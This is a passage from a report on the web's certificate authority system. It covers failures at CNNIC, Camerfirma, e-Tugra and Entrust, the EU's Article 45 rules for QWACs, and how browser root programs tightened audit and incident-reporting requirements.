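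This response was tougher than those private companies had received for similar conduct. Trustwave, a commercial authority, had knowingly supplied two intermediates for intercepting a company's internal traffic, and in 2012 Mozilla only blocked those intermediates. CNNIC had not intended any interception, but Mozilla considered its conduct worse than the earlier cases, mainly because CNNIC had broken its own written policy. By 2015 Mozilla had also warned every authority several times. Langley reported that neither Google nor CNNIC believed anyone had used the false certificates outside MCS's test network.

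### The US Federal PKI: trusted without admission

The US government has a large network of certificate authorities called the Federal PKI. It applied to join Mozilla's root program, but Mozilla thought the application would probably never succeed because bringing the whole network into line with Mozilla's policies would be so difficult. Browsers accepted the network's certificates anyway because of cross-signatures, in which one authority signs another's key and software that trusts the first authority then trusts the second.

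Symantec had regularly cross-signed the Federal Bridge, the hub of the Federal PKI, since 2009. IdenTrust, another commercial authority, did the same several times from January 2011. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made every certificate in the Federal PKI publicly trusted, though some of the authorities connected to the Bridge had no audit. The cross-signatures were also missing from the database where Mozilla expected to find them, so a root program could not easily notice them.

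Symantec said it had known of issues with the cross-signing since 2014 and was investigating whether it still needed the arrangement. It apparently did not realise that browsers would accept the certificates until Eric Mill, a technologist, pointed this out in February 2016. Symantec blamed the browsers for ignoring fields the Federal PKI uses to mark which policy a certificate falls under. IdenTrust revoked its cross-signature about a week after hearing from Mozilla, but Symantec let its own expire that July.

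Mozilla's account describes no false certificate from the Federal PKI. The government had applied openly for admission and was still waiting when two audited companies let it in. For about seven years, a single mistake in the unaudited parts of the network could have caused an incident like the Treasury's.

### Signing under orders

None of these four cases involved a known government order to sign a false certificate. A government that wants to intercept traffic openly can create its own root and require people to install it on their devices, as Kazakhstan did. It then needs neither a root program's approval nor an auditor's opinion. Browser makers eventually blocked Kazakhstan's root, according to *Can we agree on the facts about QWACs?*, an essay by the security engineer Eric Rescorla on Educated Guesswork. Mauritius planned something similar but dropped it. Rescorla considered Kazakhstan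 an easier case because the root could only harm people who had installed it.

A government whose certificate authority browsers already trust could act less visibly. For example, it could lawfully order the authority to issue a certificate for a foreign email provider. An authorised official would approve the request, staff with the right roles would activate the key, and the software would log the signature. An auditor who tests access, approvals and key handling would find that every control worked.

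The rule most likely to stop a government from using its own certificate authority to get a certificate for someone else's domain is that the applicant must control the domain. Rescorla explains that someone who controls the network between the authority and the website can supply the file that the authority fetches as proof of control. A government may be able to divert its own authority's connection, and the records will then show that the applicant passed the check. Authorities can make this harder by checking from several places on the internet.

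An audit can test whether staff followed procedures. If the procedures let staff follow state orders, a false certificate signed under such an order passes the audit. The auditor has no standing to judge the order's purpose, and secrecy laws might prevent staff from mentioning the order.

### What a limit on domains can do

Unlike an audit, the restrictions on the French and Indian roots are enforced by the browser, which compares the domain in each certificate with the list of permitted domains and rejects anything else before the user sends any data. It does this whether the certificate came from a mistake, an intruder or a minister's order.

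CNNIC's contract confined MCS to its own domains, but browsers could not enforce the contract. If CNNIC had written the same limit into the intermediate certificate, browsers would have rejected the false Google certificates that the firewall produced, without anyone having to audit MCS or rely on its judgement.

A domain limit gives no protection inside the permitted domains. ANSSI could still have signed a false certificate for any newspaper, bank or opposition party with a .fr address, and a government is most likely to want to watch its own citizens. India's list of seven domains was much narrower, and closer to what the CA Security Council recommended. Such a list suits an authority that serves only government offices, but would prevent one with many private customers from serving most of them. Each browser maker also has to adopt the limit separately for its own users.

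### The European Union's Article 45

The European Union instead limited what browser makers may refuse. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revised the eIDAS regulation on electronic identification. It covers qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which state the legal identity of a website's owner as well as its domain. Private companies often issue these certificates, but each member state's supervisory body decides which issuers go on a national trusted list.

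Better Regulation's *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (2024) reproduces the text in force, which requires browser makers to recognise QWACs and display the owner's identity. Under the exception in Better Regulation's *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (2024), a browser maker may take precautions against an identified certificate or set of certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity.

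The Commission's case rests on accountability. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (European Commission, 2025) describes QWACs as essential for trust and transparency online because they link a website to a person or company. Supporters could add that a public supervisor and legal liability back the identity check, whereas browser makers are private companies, most of them American, that are not accountable to European voters. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the revision partly to broader aims of digital sovereignty and to the poor uptake of existing trust services. ESD (2023), a lobby group for European certificate providers, dismissed an industry statement against the text by noting that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign it and had 3% of the market.

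One of critics' two main objections was that displaying an owner's identity does little good. Browsers showed company names for Extended Validation certificates until about 2019, but stopped because most users did not notice them. Rescorla cites a researcher who registered a company with the same name as the payments firm "Stripe, Inc." in another American state and obtained such a certificate in that name.

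He thought the other objection much more serious. If browsers had to accept every issuer on a national list for encrypted connections, they could not apply their own entry requirements or quickly remove an issuer that misbehaved. Last Chance for eIDAS's *How does Article 45 enable the interception of web traffic?* argued that any issuer a member state designated could then intercept traffic to any site. Mozilla had, for example, removed Certinomis, the French authority that had vouched for StartCom's new certificates, but Certinomis remained on the EU's trusted list. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against the draft.

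Few issuers were in Certinomis's position, but a single bad issuer is enough for an attack. Bozho, in *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, counted 146 root and subordinate certificates listed for QWAC issuers, 115 of which were already on at least one root program's list.

The limits on precautions also worried critics. The security researcher Helme, in *What the QWAC*, quoted a near-final text under which the national supervisor investigates a browser maker's concerns. If the supervisor leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end its precautions. The Indian case supports the critics, since Google restricted the Indian root because it could not believe the supervisor's count of false certificates. Helme also noted that the draft forbade any mandatory requirements beyond the regulation's own, which did not include public logging. Inza (2023),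 in *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation*, printed the same clause.

### How browsers apply Article 45 in 2026

The outcome so far is milder than the critics feared. Dikshit and colleagues describe two forms of QWAC in the ETSI standard TS 119 411-5, published in early 2025. In the first, the QWAC itself secures the connection, and its issuer must be on both a national trusted list and the browser's own root list. In the second, an ordinary website certificate secures the connection, and a separate QWAC bound to it identifies the site's owner. An issuer that the root programs have rejected can therefore show the user a false owner name, but it cannot use a QWAC to impersonate the domain. Rescorla had suggested this kind of separation.

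The European Commission adopted this standard for browsers in December 2025, with effect from 6 January 2027. The preamble says the rules leave browser makers free to protect connections as they see fit. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) record that Firefox began verifying and displaying QWACs on 21 July 2026. Chromium's *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* shows that developers have added the EU's trusted lists to Chrome's underlying code as the list of accepted QWAC issuers.

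The settlement may not last. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, argued that qualified issuers should not have to join browser root programs, and that public logging of QWACs should wait until there is a European system of logs. The regulation requires recognition of QWACs, but the two-certificate design is in a technical standard, which the Commission can replace without a new vote in Parliament.

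## Camerfirma and e-Tugra: long records of failure under valid audits

In January 2021 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting website certificates from Camerfirma, a Spanish certificate authority. Google and Mozilla acted on an accumulation of relatively small faults, most from the previous four years, when auditors were examining Camerfirma regularly. No intruder had taken over its systems, and nobody had shown that one of its faulty certificates had harmed a user. In 2023 both companies also removed e-Tugra, a Turkish authority, after a researcher easily got into its internal systems. E-Tugra's auditors had visited three months before he got in and reported no major fault.

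### Camerfirma's 26 issues

In *Summary of Camerfirma's Compliance Issues*, Ben Wilson (2020) asked the company to respond to a list of its failures. Mozilla may draw up such a list when it sees "an ongoing pattern of neglect or incompetence". Mozilla's *CA/Camerfirma Issues* eventually reached 26 entries, some covering several incidents. About half of the entries include who found the problem.

| Who found the problem | Issues | Examples |
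|---|---|---|
| Researchers, other authorities or root programs | 6 | Invalid domain names; intermediates missing from the CCADB |
| Camerfirma | 4 | Faulty certificates from partners; revocation of the wrong intermediate |
| Auditors, at least in part | 3 | Contradictory policy documents; faults at an intermediate that had never had an audit |
| Unclear | 13 | A certificate for an unregistered domain |

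Camerfirma detected faulty certificates from InfoCert, its parent company, in February and April 2018 but did not report them until June 2019.

One of the earliest entries concerns StartCom, which browsers had stopped trusting along with WoSign. In March 2017 Camerfirma trained StartCom's chief executive to check applicants, then issued certificates on his instructions, leaving the checking to him except for Extended Validation certificates. Camerfirma mis-issued 162 of these certificates because the form it had given StartCom left out some required fields and duplicated others.

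That summer, researchers searching the Certificate Transparency logs found Camerfirma certificates with invalid domain names. About 15 contained an internal server name or a full web address. Camerfirma had no software check on the domain name field and relied on outside partners to fill it in correctly. It promised automatic checks before issuance from February 2018, but later said they began in January 2019. It added a check on the format of domain names in August 2020.

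Camerfirma also revoked certificates late. In 2017 it left some certificates for internal names in use because the customer would not agree to revoke them. It promised to change its contracts so it could revoke on time. In September 2020 Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that ran its own intermediate under Camerfirma's root, identified another set of faulty certificates but did not expect to finish revoking them until mid-January 2021.

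Much of the trouble came from intermediates that other organisations ran. MULTICERT, a Portuguese authority, mis-issued certificates within weeks of receiving its intermediate in 2018. It then issued 174 certificates with errors in the same field that T-Systems had got wrong, and replaced them with certificates valid for longer than the rules allowed. The Government of Andorra's intermediate for email certificates went without an audit for about five years. When the first audit found several non-conformities, Camerfirma waited months before revoking the intermediate.

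In its incident reports, Camerfirma tended to blame individual lapses and promise more staff or training. After failing to record two MULTICERT intermediates in the CCADB in 2018, it said that the person responsible and their deputy had both been unavailable, and it appointed a second deputy. It later blamed overwork and said that three people would share the job. In 2019 it supplied the wrong audits for MULTICERT and said that only one person dealt with it and similar organisations. Camerfirma did not propose a rule that nobody could create an intermediate without first registering it, which would have worked whoever was on leave.

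### What Camerfirma's auditors reported

Camerfirma's WebTrust auditor, AUREN, qualified its opinion for the year to April 2018. Its findings included policy documents that contradicted each other and missing evidence that Camerfirma had checked its partners. The most serious finding was that Camerfirma's status server sometimes returned "good" for certificates on Camerfirma's own list of revoked certificates, so a browser that checked the server would have accepted them.

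This fault recurred in 2019. Camerfirma revoked the wrong MULTICERT intermediate because two had similar names and serial numbers, then withdrew the revocation, which the rules do not permit. The inquiry showed that the server and the list disagreed again. The 2018 audit had therefore caught a real weakness, but the repair had failed or not lasted.

Camerfirma was meanwhile moving from WebTrust to an ETSI audit by another firm, AENOR, which found major non-conformities and refused to certify Camerfirma until it had resolved them. Camerfirma had decided not to run both audits in parallel, to save money, so no audit covered the 25 days from 14 April to 8 May 2018. AENOR was right to refuse, but its refusal left a gap that nobody could fill afterwards, and Ryan Sleevi thought the only remedy was to distrust Camerfirma.

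Mozilla's list mentions no qualified opinion before 2018, although some faults were much older. Every certificate Camerfirma had issued since 2003 broke a Mozilla rule about how a certificate identifies the key that signed it. An auditor who tested only against the WebTrust criteria would have had no reason to check for this. Two certificates for internal names, which Camerfirma should have revoked in October 2016, plainly breached the Baseline Requirements, and a search of Camerfirma's own database would have found them. When asked why they were still valid, Camerfirma said it had relied on its auditors to detect any non-compliance.

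The keys of three Camerfirma intermediates could be used to sign responses about whether other certificates were still valid, so anyone who kept a copy could have declared a revoked certificate good. Camerfirma reported that it had destroyed the keys in October 2020, but only its own staff witnessed the destruction, which an auditor could have confirmed independently.

### Camerfirma's defence

Ramiro Muñoz, responding for Camerfirma, counted 28 reports on Mozilla's bug tracker between 2017 and 2020, six to eight each year. Reports about Camerfirma's own systems fell from five in 2017 to one in 2020, and the rest of the 2020 reports concerned organisations that ran intermediates under its root. Sleevi replied that this showed how badly Camerfirma supervised them. Both interpretations fit the figures, but Camerfirma had chosen to give these organisations their intermediates and was responsible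 for what they signed.

Muñoz also argued that Camerfirma had never harmed anyone and should not be grouped with DigiNotar or WoSign. Sleevi called Camerfirma "as bad or worse". That is hard to accept, since DigiNotar's failure exposed the email of Iranian users and WoSign falsified dates. Sleevi was more convincing when he compared Camerfirma to a borrower who defaults on $100 and then asks for $1 million because the bank's loss was small. On this view, an authority's harmless mistakes matter because they show how it would handle a dangerous one.

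An exchange in January 2021 supports him. Camerfirma had said that an unauthorised certificate for a subdomain posed no threat because the subdomain did not exist. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explained that an attacker who controls a victim's network can fake an address for the subdomain, present the certificate, and then set cookies for the whole site. Camerfirma replied that this certificate and its key had never left a protected environment. That may well be true, but its first answer showed a poor grasp of how such an attack works.

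According to Wayne Thayer, Mozilla had also warned Camerfirma in April 2018, when it refused to admit the company's newer roots and made clear that trust in the older ones was at risk. In January 2021 Camerfirma proposed ten measures, including a review of every certificate it had issued. Critics pointed out that it had promised some of them years before.

On 25 January, Google announced that Chrome 90, due in April, would reject all Camerfirma's website certificates, old and new. Mozilla (2021) also stopped trusting website certificates from Camerfirma's two 2008 roots. By Sleevi's rough count, these roots had little more than 9,000 valid website certificates under them, so removing the roots would disrupt few sites.

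### An outsider in e-Tugra's systems

Ian Carroll, a security researcher, suspected that the applications certificate authorities put on the internet had holes that were easy to find. He described what he found at one of them in *Security concerns with the e-Tugra certificate authority* (2022). Several of e-Tugra's internal tools displayed the default administrator's name and password on their home page. The password still worked on a server that stored logs, where it gave him access to more than 14 million log entries and let him add users. e-Tugra had changed the password on another tool, but its login page let any visitor sign up, and he could use the new account to reach an administrative panel.

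The panel contained the emails, text messages and documents that e-Tugra's systems had sent and received, including customers' identity cards. *Review of e-Tugra's Inclusion in Mozilla's Root Store* (Wilson, 2023) put the total at 568,647 emails and 251,230 documents.

The emails included password resets for the portal where e-Tugra's customers bought certificates. An outsider could have requested a reset for any customer, read the code in the panel and taken over the account. E-Tugra confirmed that the portal could reissue certificates for domains it had already validated, so the outsider might then have obtained a working certificate for the customer's site. Carroll did not carry out the whole attack. He could also edit a template for the emails used to prove control of a domain, but the template appeared to be out of use.

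### E-Tugra's answers

By its own timeline, e-Tugra closed the exposed sites 33 minutes after receiving Carroll's email on 13 November 2022. Its explanations were less satisfactory. E-Tugra (2022) reported that the incident involved no certificates, that Carroll had opened only three documents, and that the exposed application was separate from the systems that issued certificates.

Google's Chrome team tested the last claim with one of Carroll's screenshots, which listed emails telling customers that their certificates were ready. The team looked up four of the domains in the Certificate Transparency logs and found that each email had followed its certificate by about 11 minutes, which suggested an automatic connection between the systems. E-Tugra then described a "one-way" flow of information between them.

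E-Tugra later said that the panel displayed reset codes only after they had expired, which took three minutes. Carroll produced screenshots in which a code reached his inbox and the panel in the same minute. E-Tugra also pointed out that he had tried and failed to order a certificate, but that was because the website did not accept his American credit card.

E-Tugra promised a new penetration test starting on 18 November, but the testing did not begin until February 2023. A first summary, published in April, listed four medium and nine low-level vulnerabilities but revealed little about what the testers had examined. E-Tugra never explained how an internal tool had come to be on the internet with open registration.

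Google announced that it would remove e-Tugra's roots, and Mozilla followed on 11 July. Wilson wrote that the security holes alone might not have led Mozilla to remove the roots, but that e-Tugra's inadequate answers had compounded them. The removal did not affect users, because e-Tugra was not using these roots. It sold certificates issued by SSL.com, an American authority, and Mozilla allowed it to continue as a reseller.

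### What e-Tugra's auditor had examined

LSTI, a French assessment body, audited e-Tugra under the ETSI scheme from 1 to 4 August 2022. LSTI's *Audit Attestation for E-TUGRA* (2023) covers the company's main site in Ankara and its backup data centre in Istanbul. It reports no major non-conformities and 12 minor ones, seven about documentation and five about implementation. The public letter gives little more than a clause number for each.

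E-Tugra said it had put the exposed application online by mistake on 10 October, two months after the audit. If so, LSTI could not have found it during the audit. E-Tugra had a better chance of finding it, since the application stayed online for nearly five weeks and the company said it scanned its systems every month.

Other faults may have existed in August, though e-Tugra gave no date for them. The customer portal, which was public by design, accepted four-digit login codes with no apparent limit on guesses. Carroll also reported a flaw that let anyone who knew an account's identifier log in without a password.

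It is unclear whether LSTI looked at the portal. Its letter lists e-Tugra's own roots and intermediates, but the portal sold SSL.com's certificates. In *SSL.com*, a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, Chris Clements asked why SSL.com had not noticed the weaknesses. SSL.com replied that it carried out all the domain checks itself and did not monitor its resellers' portals, which it considered outside an authority's obligations. Both authorities were audited, but quite possibly neither audit covered the portal.

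LSTI's *Audit Attestation for E-TUGRA* (2021) recorded faults in the company's incident management, and the next year's letter recorded another under the same clause. LSTI rated all of them minor, but they look more important in hindsight because E-Tugra later lost its place in Mozilla's list largely for handling an incident badly. Neither letter's audit period covers the 13 days from 25 July to 6 August 2021, although Mozilla did not give this gap as a reason for removal.

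In February 2023 LSTI reissued the 2022 letter to add a missing certificate. The new version still reports no "critical findings" and does not mention the break-in, which had been public for 11 weeks. This was correct, because the break-in came after the audit period, but a reader who looked only at the letter's date could easily have been misled.

### Why an opinion starts afresh and a file does not

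Camerfirma's failures occurred over years and were visible to anyone who followed Mozilla's bug tracker. Most looked minor when they appeared, such as a misspelled name, a late disclosure, or a certificate valid for too long. E-Tugra's worst failure was a basic security hole that an outsider found with a web browser. Annual audits are poorly suited to catching either kind of failure, because each one covers too short a period to show a slow pattern and they are too infrequent to catch an insecure application that goes online between them.

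If an authority repairs a fault before the next audit period begins, the next auditor has no reason to mention it, and under the ETSI scheme a corrected non-conformity is closed. Auditors do return to old problems. LSTI, for example, undertook to check the following year whether e-Tugra's earlier repairs had lasted. But such checks cover individual repairs, and no clause requires the auditor to consider whether an authority has needed too many. An authority that changes auditors, as Camerfirma did, also loses the people who remember its earlier faults.

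A root program can judge a certificate authority over a longer period because its bug reports stay public after it closes them. Mozilla could compare Camerfirma's faulty status server of 2019 with the audit finding of 2018, and the late revocations of 2020 with the promises of 2017. It had done the same with Certinomis. Böck's *Certificate authority Certinomis removed from Firefox browser* describes how an outsider's report about an unregistered domain led Mozilla to collect the company's earlier incidents, including its help for StartCom.

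A drawback of this method is that an authority adds to the case against itself whenever it reports an incident. One participant argued against giving Camerfirma a last chance because the company would then have a strong motive to hide its next mistake. Every authority with a long record of incidents has some of the same motive. Root programs can reduce it by judging an authority mainly on how it responds to incidents, as Mozilla did with e-Tugra, and by treating concealment as worse than the original fault.

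### Was distrust proportionate?

Camerfirma asked which rule justified its removal, and said that other trusted authorities had more and worse incidents. A participant pointed to the clause in Mozilla's policy that lets Mozilla remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". That clause gave Mozilla the power to remove Camerfirma, but didn't address whether it was treating authorities equally. Muñoz also objected that counting an authority's certificates to decide whether to remove it would favour the biggest companies.

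He had a point. Symantec's customers had more than a year to replace their certificates, while Camerfirma's had less than three months. Sparing users disruption is reasonable, but in practice it means a small authority can be distrusted for faults that a large one might survive.

Camerfirma had a better excuse for late revocation than some critics allowed. One of its faulty intermediates served smartcards in the health sector, and revoking it on time would have disabled cards that people were using. Camerfirma argued that in such cases revocation would do more damage than the fault. But an authority that knows its customers cannot replace certificates quickly can warn them about revocation deadlines before they buy, or offer them certificates from a private root that browsers do not trust.

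E-Tugra mainly asked Mozilla to wait for its next audit, due at the end of July 2023, which e-Tugra expected to confirm that no certificate had been affected. An auditor might have confirmed this from the logs, but this was not what Mozilla had objected to, and a clean report could not have made up for months of inaccurate answers.

Size did not fully protect Entrust, a large American authority whose customers included banks and governments. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing several years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Mozilla made a similar decision. Both browsers continued to accept certificates that Entrust had already issued, which Chrome had not done for Camerfirma.

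A month before Google's announcement, Mozilla (2024) counted 24 recent policy failures, such as slow replies to problem reports, at Entrust, DigiCert, D-Trust and other authorities. DigiCert and D-Trust remained trusted, so an authority cannot tell how close it is to removal by counting its incidents.

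## How browsers tightened audit requirements after each failure

Entrust faced much stricter audit rules when it lost Chrome's trust in 2024 than DigiNotar had faced in 2011. Browser makers often added these rules soon after a failure that audits had missed. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* lists sixteen versions of its policy between February 2011 and June 2026. The archive gives dates for the changes but not reasons, so most links between a rule and a failure are inferred from the timing and from what the rule would have prevented.

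| Date | Change | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | The CA/Browser Forum adopts the Baseline Requirements | DigiNotar, in part |
| August 2012 | The Forum adopts network security rules | DigiNotar |
| February 2013 | Mozilla requires Baseline Requirements audits, and disclosure and audit of unrestricted intermediates | Trustwave's interception certificates |
| May 2017 | The CCADB gets its first common policy | Symantec's incomplete disclosures |
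| By February 2019 | Audit letters must list fingerprints and other set details | Disputes over what Symantec's audits covered |
| October 2019 | Software starts checking letters for intermediates | The same disputes |
| 2020 | Mozilla checks the qualifications of audit teams | Poor audits of WoSign and of Symantec's partners |
| February 2023 | The CCADB issues common rules for incident reports | Slow and incomplete answers from several authorities |
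| March 2025 | Audits must cover keys that have no certificate yet | None known |

### From new rules to unbroken audits

The Forum had begun drafting the Baseline Requirements before the DigiNotar break-in, so the break-in cannot have been their only cause. The network security rules are a more direct response, covering patching, access between networks and logging, all of which were weak at DigiNotar.

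A general WebTrust audit did not test compliance with either set of rules. Mozilla therefore required a separate Baseline Requirements audit in version 2.1 of its policy, with compliance due by February 2014. The same version required authorities either to restrict each intermediate technically or to disclose it and have it audited. CNNIC broke this rule in 2015, and in 2016 Symantec wrongly told Mozilla that it had disclosed all its intermediates and their audits. Under the current CCADB policy (CCADB, 2026), an authority must record a new intermediate within seven days and before the intermediate issues publicly trusted certificates.

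Gaps between audits were another weakness. Camerfirma, for example, had 25 unaudited days. The CCADB now warns root programs when an authority's audit periods are not consecutive, although the warning cannot show what happened during the gap. Mozilla's rule on continuous audits also covers "parked" keys, which have no certificate yet, and the auditor must identify each one by its hash.

Auditors also have to report on how keys are created and retired. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an applicant to show that it generated its root key within the past five years and to supply an auditor's report on the key ceremony. Mozilla adopted the same age limit in July 2026. An intermediate or root certificate must appear in every audit letter up to and including the first one after it expires, the authority revokes it, or an auditor sees the authority destroy its key.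 Camerfirma destroyed three keys in 2020 with only its own staff present.

ETSI wrote similar demands for European audits into TS 119 403-2, the specification that auditors were planning to make binding during the T-Systems dispute of 2018. It requires a full audit every year and sets minimum contents for the public audit letter. Mozilla now also requires European assessors to belong to ACAB'c, their industry council, and to use its letter template. Chrome still accepts ETSI audits only at its discretion.

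The rules on auditors' qualifications are less impressive. Each report must come with details of the audit team's size, training, experience and credentials, and the names of any outside specialists. CCADB's *Information for Auditors* says root programs check at least once a year that each firm is still accredited. The annual check would have exposed Smart IT, the unlicensed auditor used by Symantec's partner Certsuperior, but Ernst & Young Hong Kong would probably have passed.

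### How software checks an audit letter

The root programs that use the CCADB trust about 150 roots and, through them, about 3,000 intermediates. Checking all of these against audit letters by hand would be slow, so a program supplied by Microsoft does most of the checking. According to CCADB's *Audit Letter Validation (ALV)*, the certificate authority enters the web address of each letter in the database, and the program downloads the letter and searches its text.

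| Field | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Location | An address on a list of known sites, such as the auditor's or CPA Canada's |
| File | A PDF that it can download and read as text |
| Names | The authority and the auditor, as the CCADB records them |
| Dates | The start and end of the audit period and the date of the letter, in an accepted format |
| Criteria | The standards and versions required for the certificate's uses |
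| Fingerprints | The fingerprint of each certificate, in the required format |

The program searches for an intermediate certificate's fingerprint in every type of audit the certificate needs. An intermediate that can issue website certificates must appear in the general, network security and Baseline Requirements reports. If the program cannot find the fingerprint, the authority first checks the formatting. If the auditor left the certificate out, the authority must file an incident report and then either obtain a corrected audit letter or revoke the certificate.

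Kathleen Wilson (2019) announced audit letter validation for intermediate certificates on 8 October in *Audit Letter Validation (ALV) on intermediate certs in CCADB*, and the check found omissions as soon as it began. IdenTrust (2019) found that 14 of its intermediates had failed the check, but reported no mis-issued certificates or security problems among them. Amazon Trust Services later traced its own failures to two intermediates that it had never used.

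People still have to read some letters, including point-in-time audits and qualified WebTrust reports without a seal, which root programs must confirm with the auditor. The software also doesn't check the authority's policy documents, although the letter must list their versions and dates, so a root program's staff have to catch any omissions themselves. In the online discussion *CCADB Policy Mis-alignment*, a participant noticed that a 2023 letter for the authority ACCV gave a version number but no date.

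A larger limitation is that the program checks only the audit letter, not how well the audit was done. It cannot detect whether the auditor tested 25 certificates or 25,000, or inspected the data centre carefully. Ernst & Young's clean reports on Comodo, which left out several publicly known incidents, could have passed every check. The program has still settled many disputes about which certificates an audit covered, and it does this well.

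### Six roots that passed the check

Even the list of certificates in an audit report can be wrong without the program noticing. In June 2025 Mozilla told the CA/Browser Forum that several recent reports had left out certificates. Some authorities had misunderstood the scope and listed only the certificates they used for a given purpose, although the rules cover every certificate that could be used for it. Others had communicated poorly with their auditors or had never formally agreed on a list. To fix this, authorities began confirming the scope in writing before the audit and comparing it with the CCADB's full list of certificates.

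Morton (2025), in *Entrust*, reported that an S/MIME audit of the company for the year to February 2024 had left out six roots. S/MIME is the standard for signing and encrypting email. Entrust considered the six roots out of scope because it had never used them for email, but browsers and operating systems would have accepted email certificates issued under them.

Entrust tested a draft of the report in March 2024 and submitted the final version in May. The program marked all ten fields as passed, including "AllThumbprintsListed" ("thumbprint" is another word for fingerprint). Morton suggested that this field might not be a valid test for missing certificates. The program had probably compared the report with the roots Entrust submitted for that audit, not with all the roots that needed to be audited.

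Nobody noticed the omission for nine months. Entrust and its auditor, Deloitte, found it on 26 February 2025 while reviewing the CCADB. A week later, an outsider who had been following a public list of disclosure problems raised it on a mailing list. Entrust promised a complete report by the end of May, but the new report also had errors in its fingerprints, and the auditor had to reissue it along with four others.

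Nobody had issued an email certificate under these roots, and other audits had covered the protection of their keys, so the direct risk was small. But a similar mistake about scope had left Symantec's two NTT DoCoMo intermediates unaudited. CCADB guidance is now for auditors to download the database's full list and filter it by what each certificate can technically do, because lists compiled by hand have often been incomplete. Auditors who follow this advice no longer depend on the client's view of what is in scope.

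### What audits now disclose

The most useful change to audit letters closes the loophole that Comodo's clean reports had exposed. A letter must now list every incident that occurred or remained open during the audit period, whether the authority or an outsider reported it, along with the auditor's own findings. The auditor should also say whether the authority's public account is accurate and whether its fixes address the cause.

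The policy also forbids auditors to describe a breach as a "recommendation" or an "opportunity for improvement". The certificate authority must file a public incident report on every finding, including those that a European assessor rates as minor. In 2018, TÜViT had treated minor findings at T-Systems as confidential.

Outsiders can now see some of the problems that auditors find at certificate authorities. In April 2025, LSTI, the assessor for the Romanian authority certSIGN, issued audit letters with five minor non-conformities, which Petcu described on Bugzilla.

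| Finding | Cause, according to certSIGN | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| A practice statement did not say which policy each identifier stood for | It gave the identifiers only as numbers | Add the policies' abbreviations |
| Test certificates of some types not yet on sale bypassed normal registration, with no assurance that they would stay within testing | It had used test certificates only on test platforms | Revise the practice statements and test procedures |
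| The terms and conditions omitted one certificate type | It published the update late | Update both documents together |
| A test certificate from 2023 listed its owner's details in the wrong order | It had revoked the valid certificates with this fault but left this one, which had expired | Replace the certificate |
| A practice statement contradicted itself on identity checks | Deleted text returned by mistake, and the reviewer missed it | Correct the text and change the review process |

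Three of the findings concern documents, and the faulty certificate had already appeared in an earlier incident report. The finding on test certificates is more serious, since Symantec's troubles began with staff who issued test certificates outside the normal process. certSIGN's explanation isn't really adequate, because the company denied using test certificates in production, yet its fix was to write rules for using them there.

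Because the report was public, others could question it. One commenter asked whether the faulty certificates had gone through automatic checks, and Chrome's representative asked for a separate report on each finding so that people could examine the causes properly. certSIGN then filed five reports. Weak explanations are now more likely to be challenged, although this doesn't make the audit itself more thorough.

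Ordinary WebTrust and ETSI reports still reveal little about the controls and tests behind them, as Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges. In April 2026, Ben Wilson proposed changes in *MRSP 3.1* to close the gap between general audit opinions and the practices they are supposed to cover.

In response, Mozilla is making the Detailed Controls Report compulsory for authorities that issue website certificates, starting with annual audits that begin on or after 1 July 2027. The report must state the extent of the auditor's tests and any limits on them, which should give Mozilla much of the information that the root programs failed to obtain in the sampling dispute of March 2026. An authority must supply its latest report within 30 days of a request and may not sign an audit contract that prevents this.

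Mozilla will keep the reports confidential and expects to read them only when it has a reason, such as an incident or an application. Authorities may also black out details that would endanger their systems. This is a sensible compromise for information about network defences, but Mozilla cannot use a report to detect a poor audit if nobody requests it. The first full-year reports cannot arrive before the summer of 2028.

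### Checks that run alongside the audit

Since March 2025, the Baseline Requirements have also made linting mandatory. Software checks each certificate against the rules before the authority signs it, so the authority can stop a faulty certificate before issuing it. Unlike an auditor, who sees only a sample, a linter checks every certificate.

A linter catches only the errors its programmers wrote checks for. Ben Wilson (2024), in *Browser News*, reported that a few authorities had mis-issued certificates because their linters were out of date when the Baseline Requirements changed. Mozilla (2026) was still advising authorities in March to add checks for problems that linting tools might miss. Linting also does not check whether the applicant controls the domain, so WoSign's certificate for github.com could have been correctly formed. An intruder who controls a signing server, as at DigiNotar,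 may be able to skip the linter.

Chrome's root program does its own checks on authorities between audits. In the e-Tugra case, its staff compared the company's statements with public certificate logs. From March 2027, authorities must keep test certificates on public websites and renew them at least every 30 days, to prove that their automatic issuing systems work. Chrome can also demand information within 14 days or order an extra audit, for example to confirm that an authority has fixed a problem.

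Chrome also requires an authority to give three weeks' notice and get its express approval before signing an intermediate for an outside organisation to run, or cross-signing an authority that Chrome does not trust. CNNIC's certificate for MCS and Certinomis's signature for StartCom would both have needed this approval. The rule depends on the authority asking, but one that doesn't ask can no longer claim, as CNNIC did, that a private contract was enough.

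CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026) require a certificate authority to publish at least a preliminary report within 72 hours of learning of an incident or a new audit finding. A full report is due within 14 days of that first disclosure, and the authority must answer questions within seven days. The report must give the cause and dates, and state whether the authority, an outsider or an audit revealed the problem. DigiNotar kept its break-in quiet for more than a month. Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* now requires authorities to report serious vulnerabilities and break-ins within 24 hours, though the first notice can be confidential.

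The duty to report audit findings may be the most valuable of these rules. KPMG twice reported that Symantec's partners lacked audits, and Mozilla raised no objection when it received the opinions. Today each finding would open a public case in which Symantec would have to answer questions. Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* also sets a minimum response to missing audits or serious qualifications: opening such a case and asking for a repair plan.

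### Better detection or better paperwork

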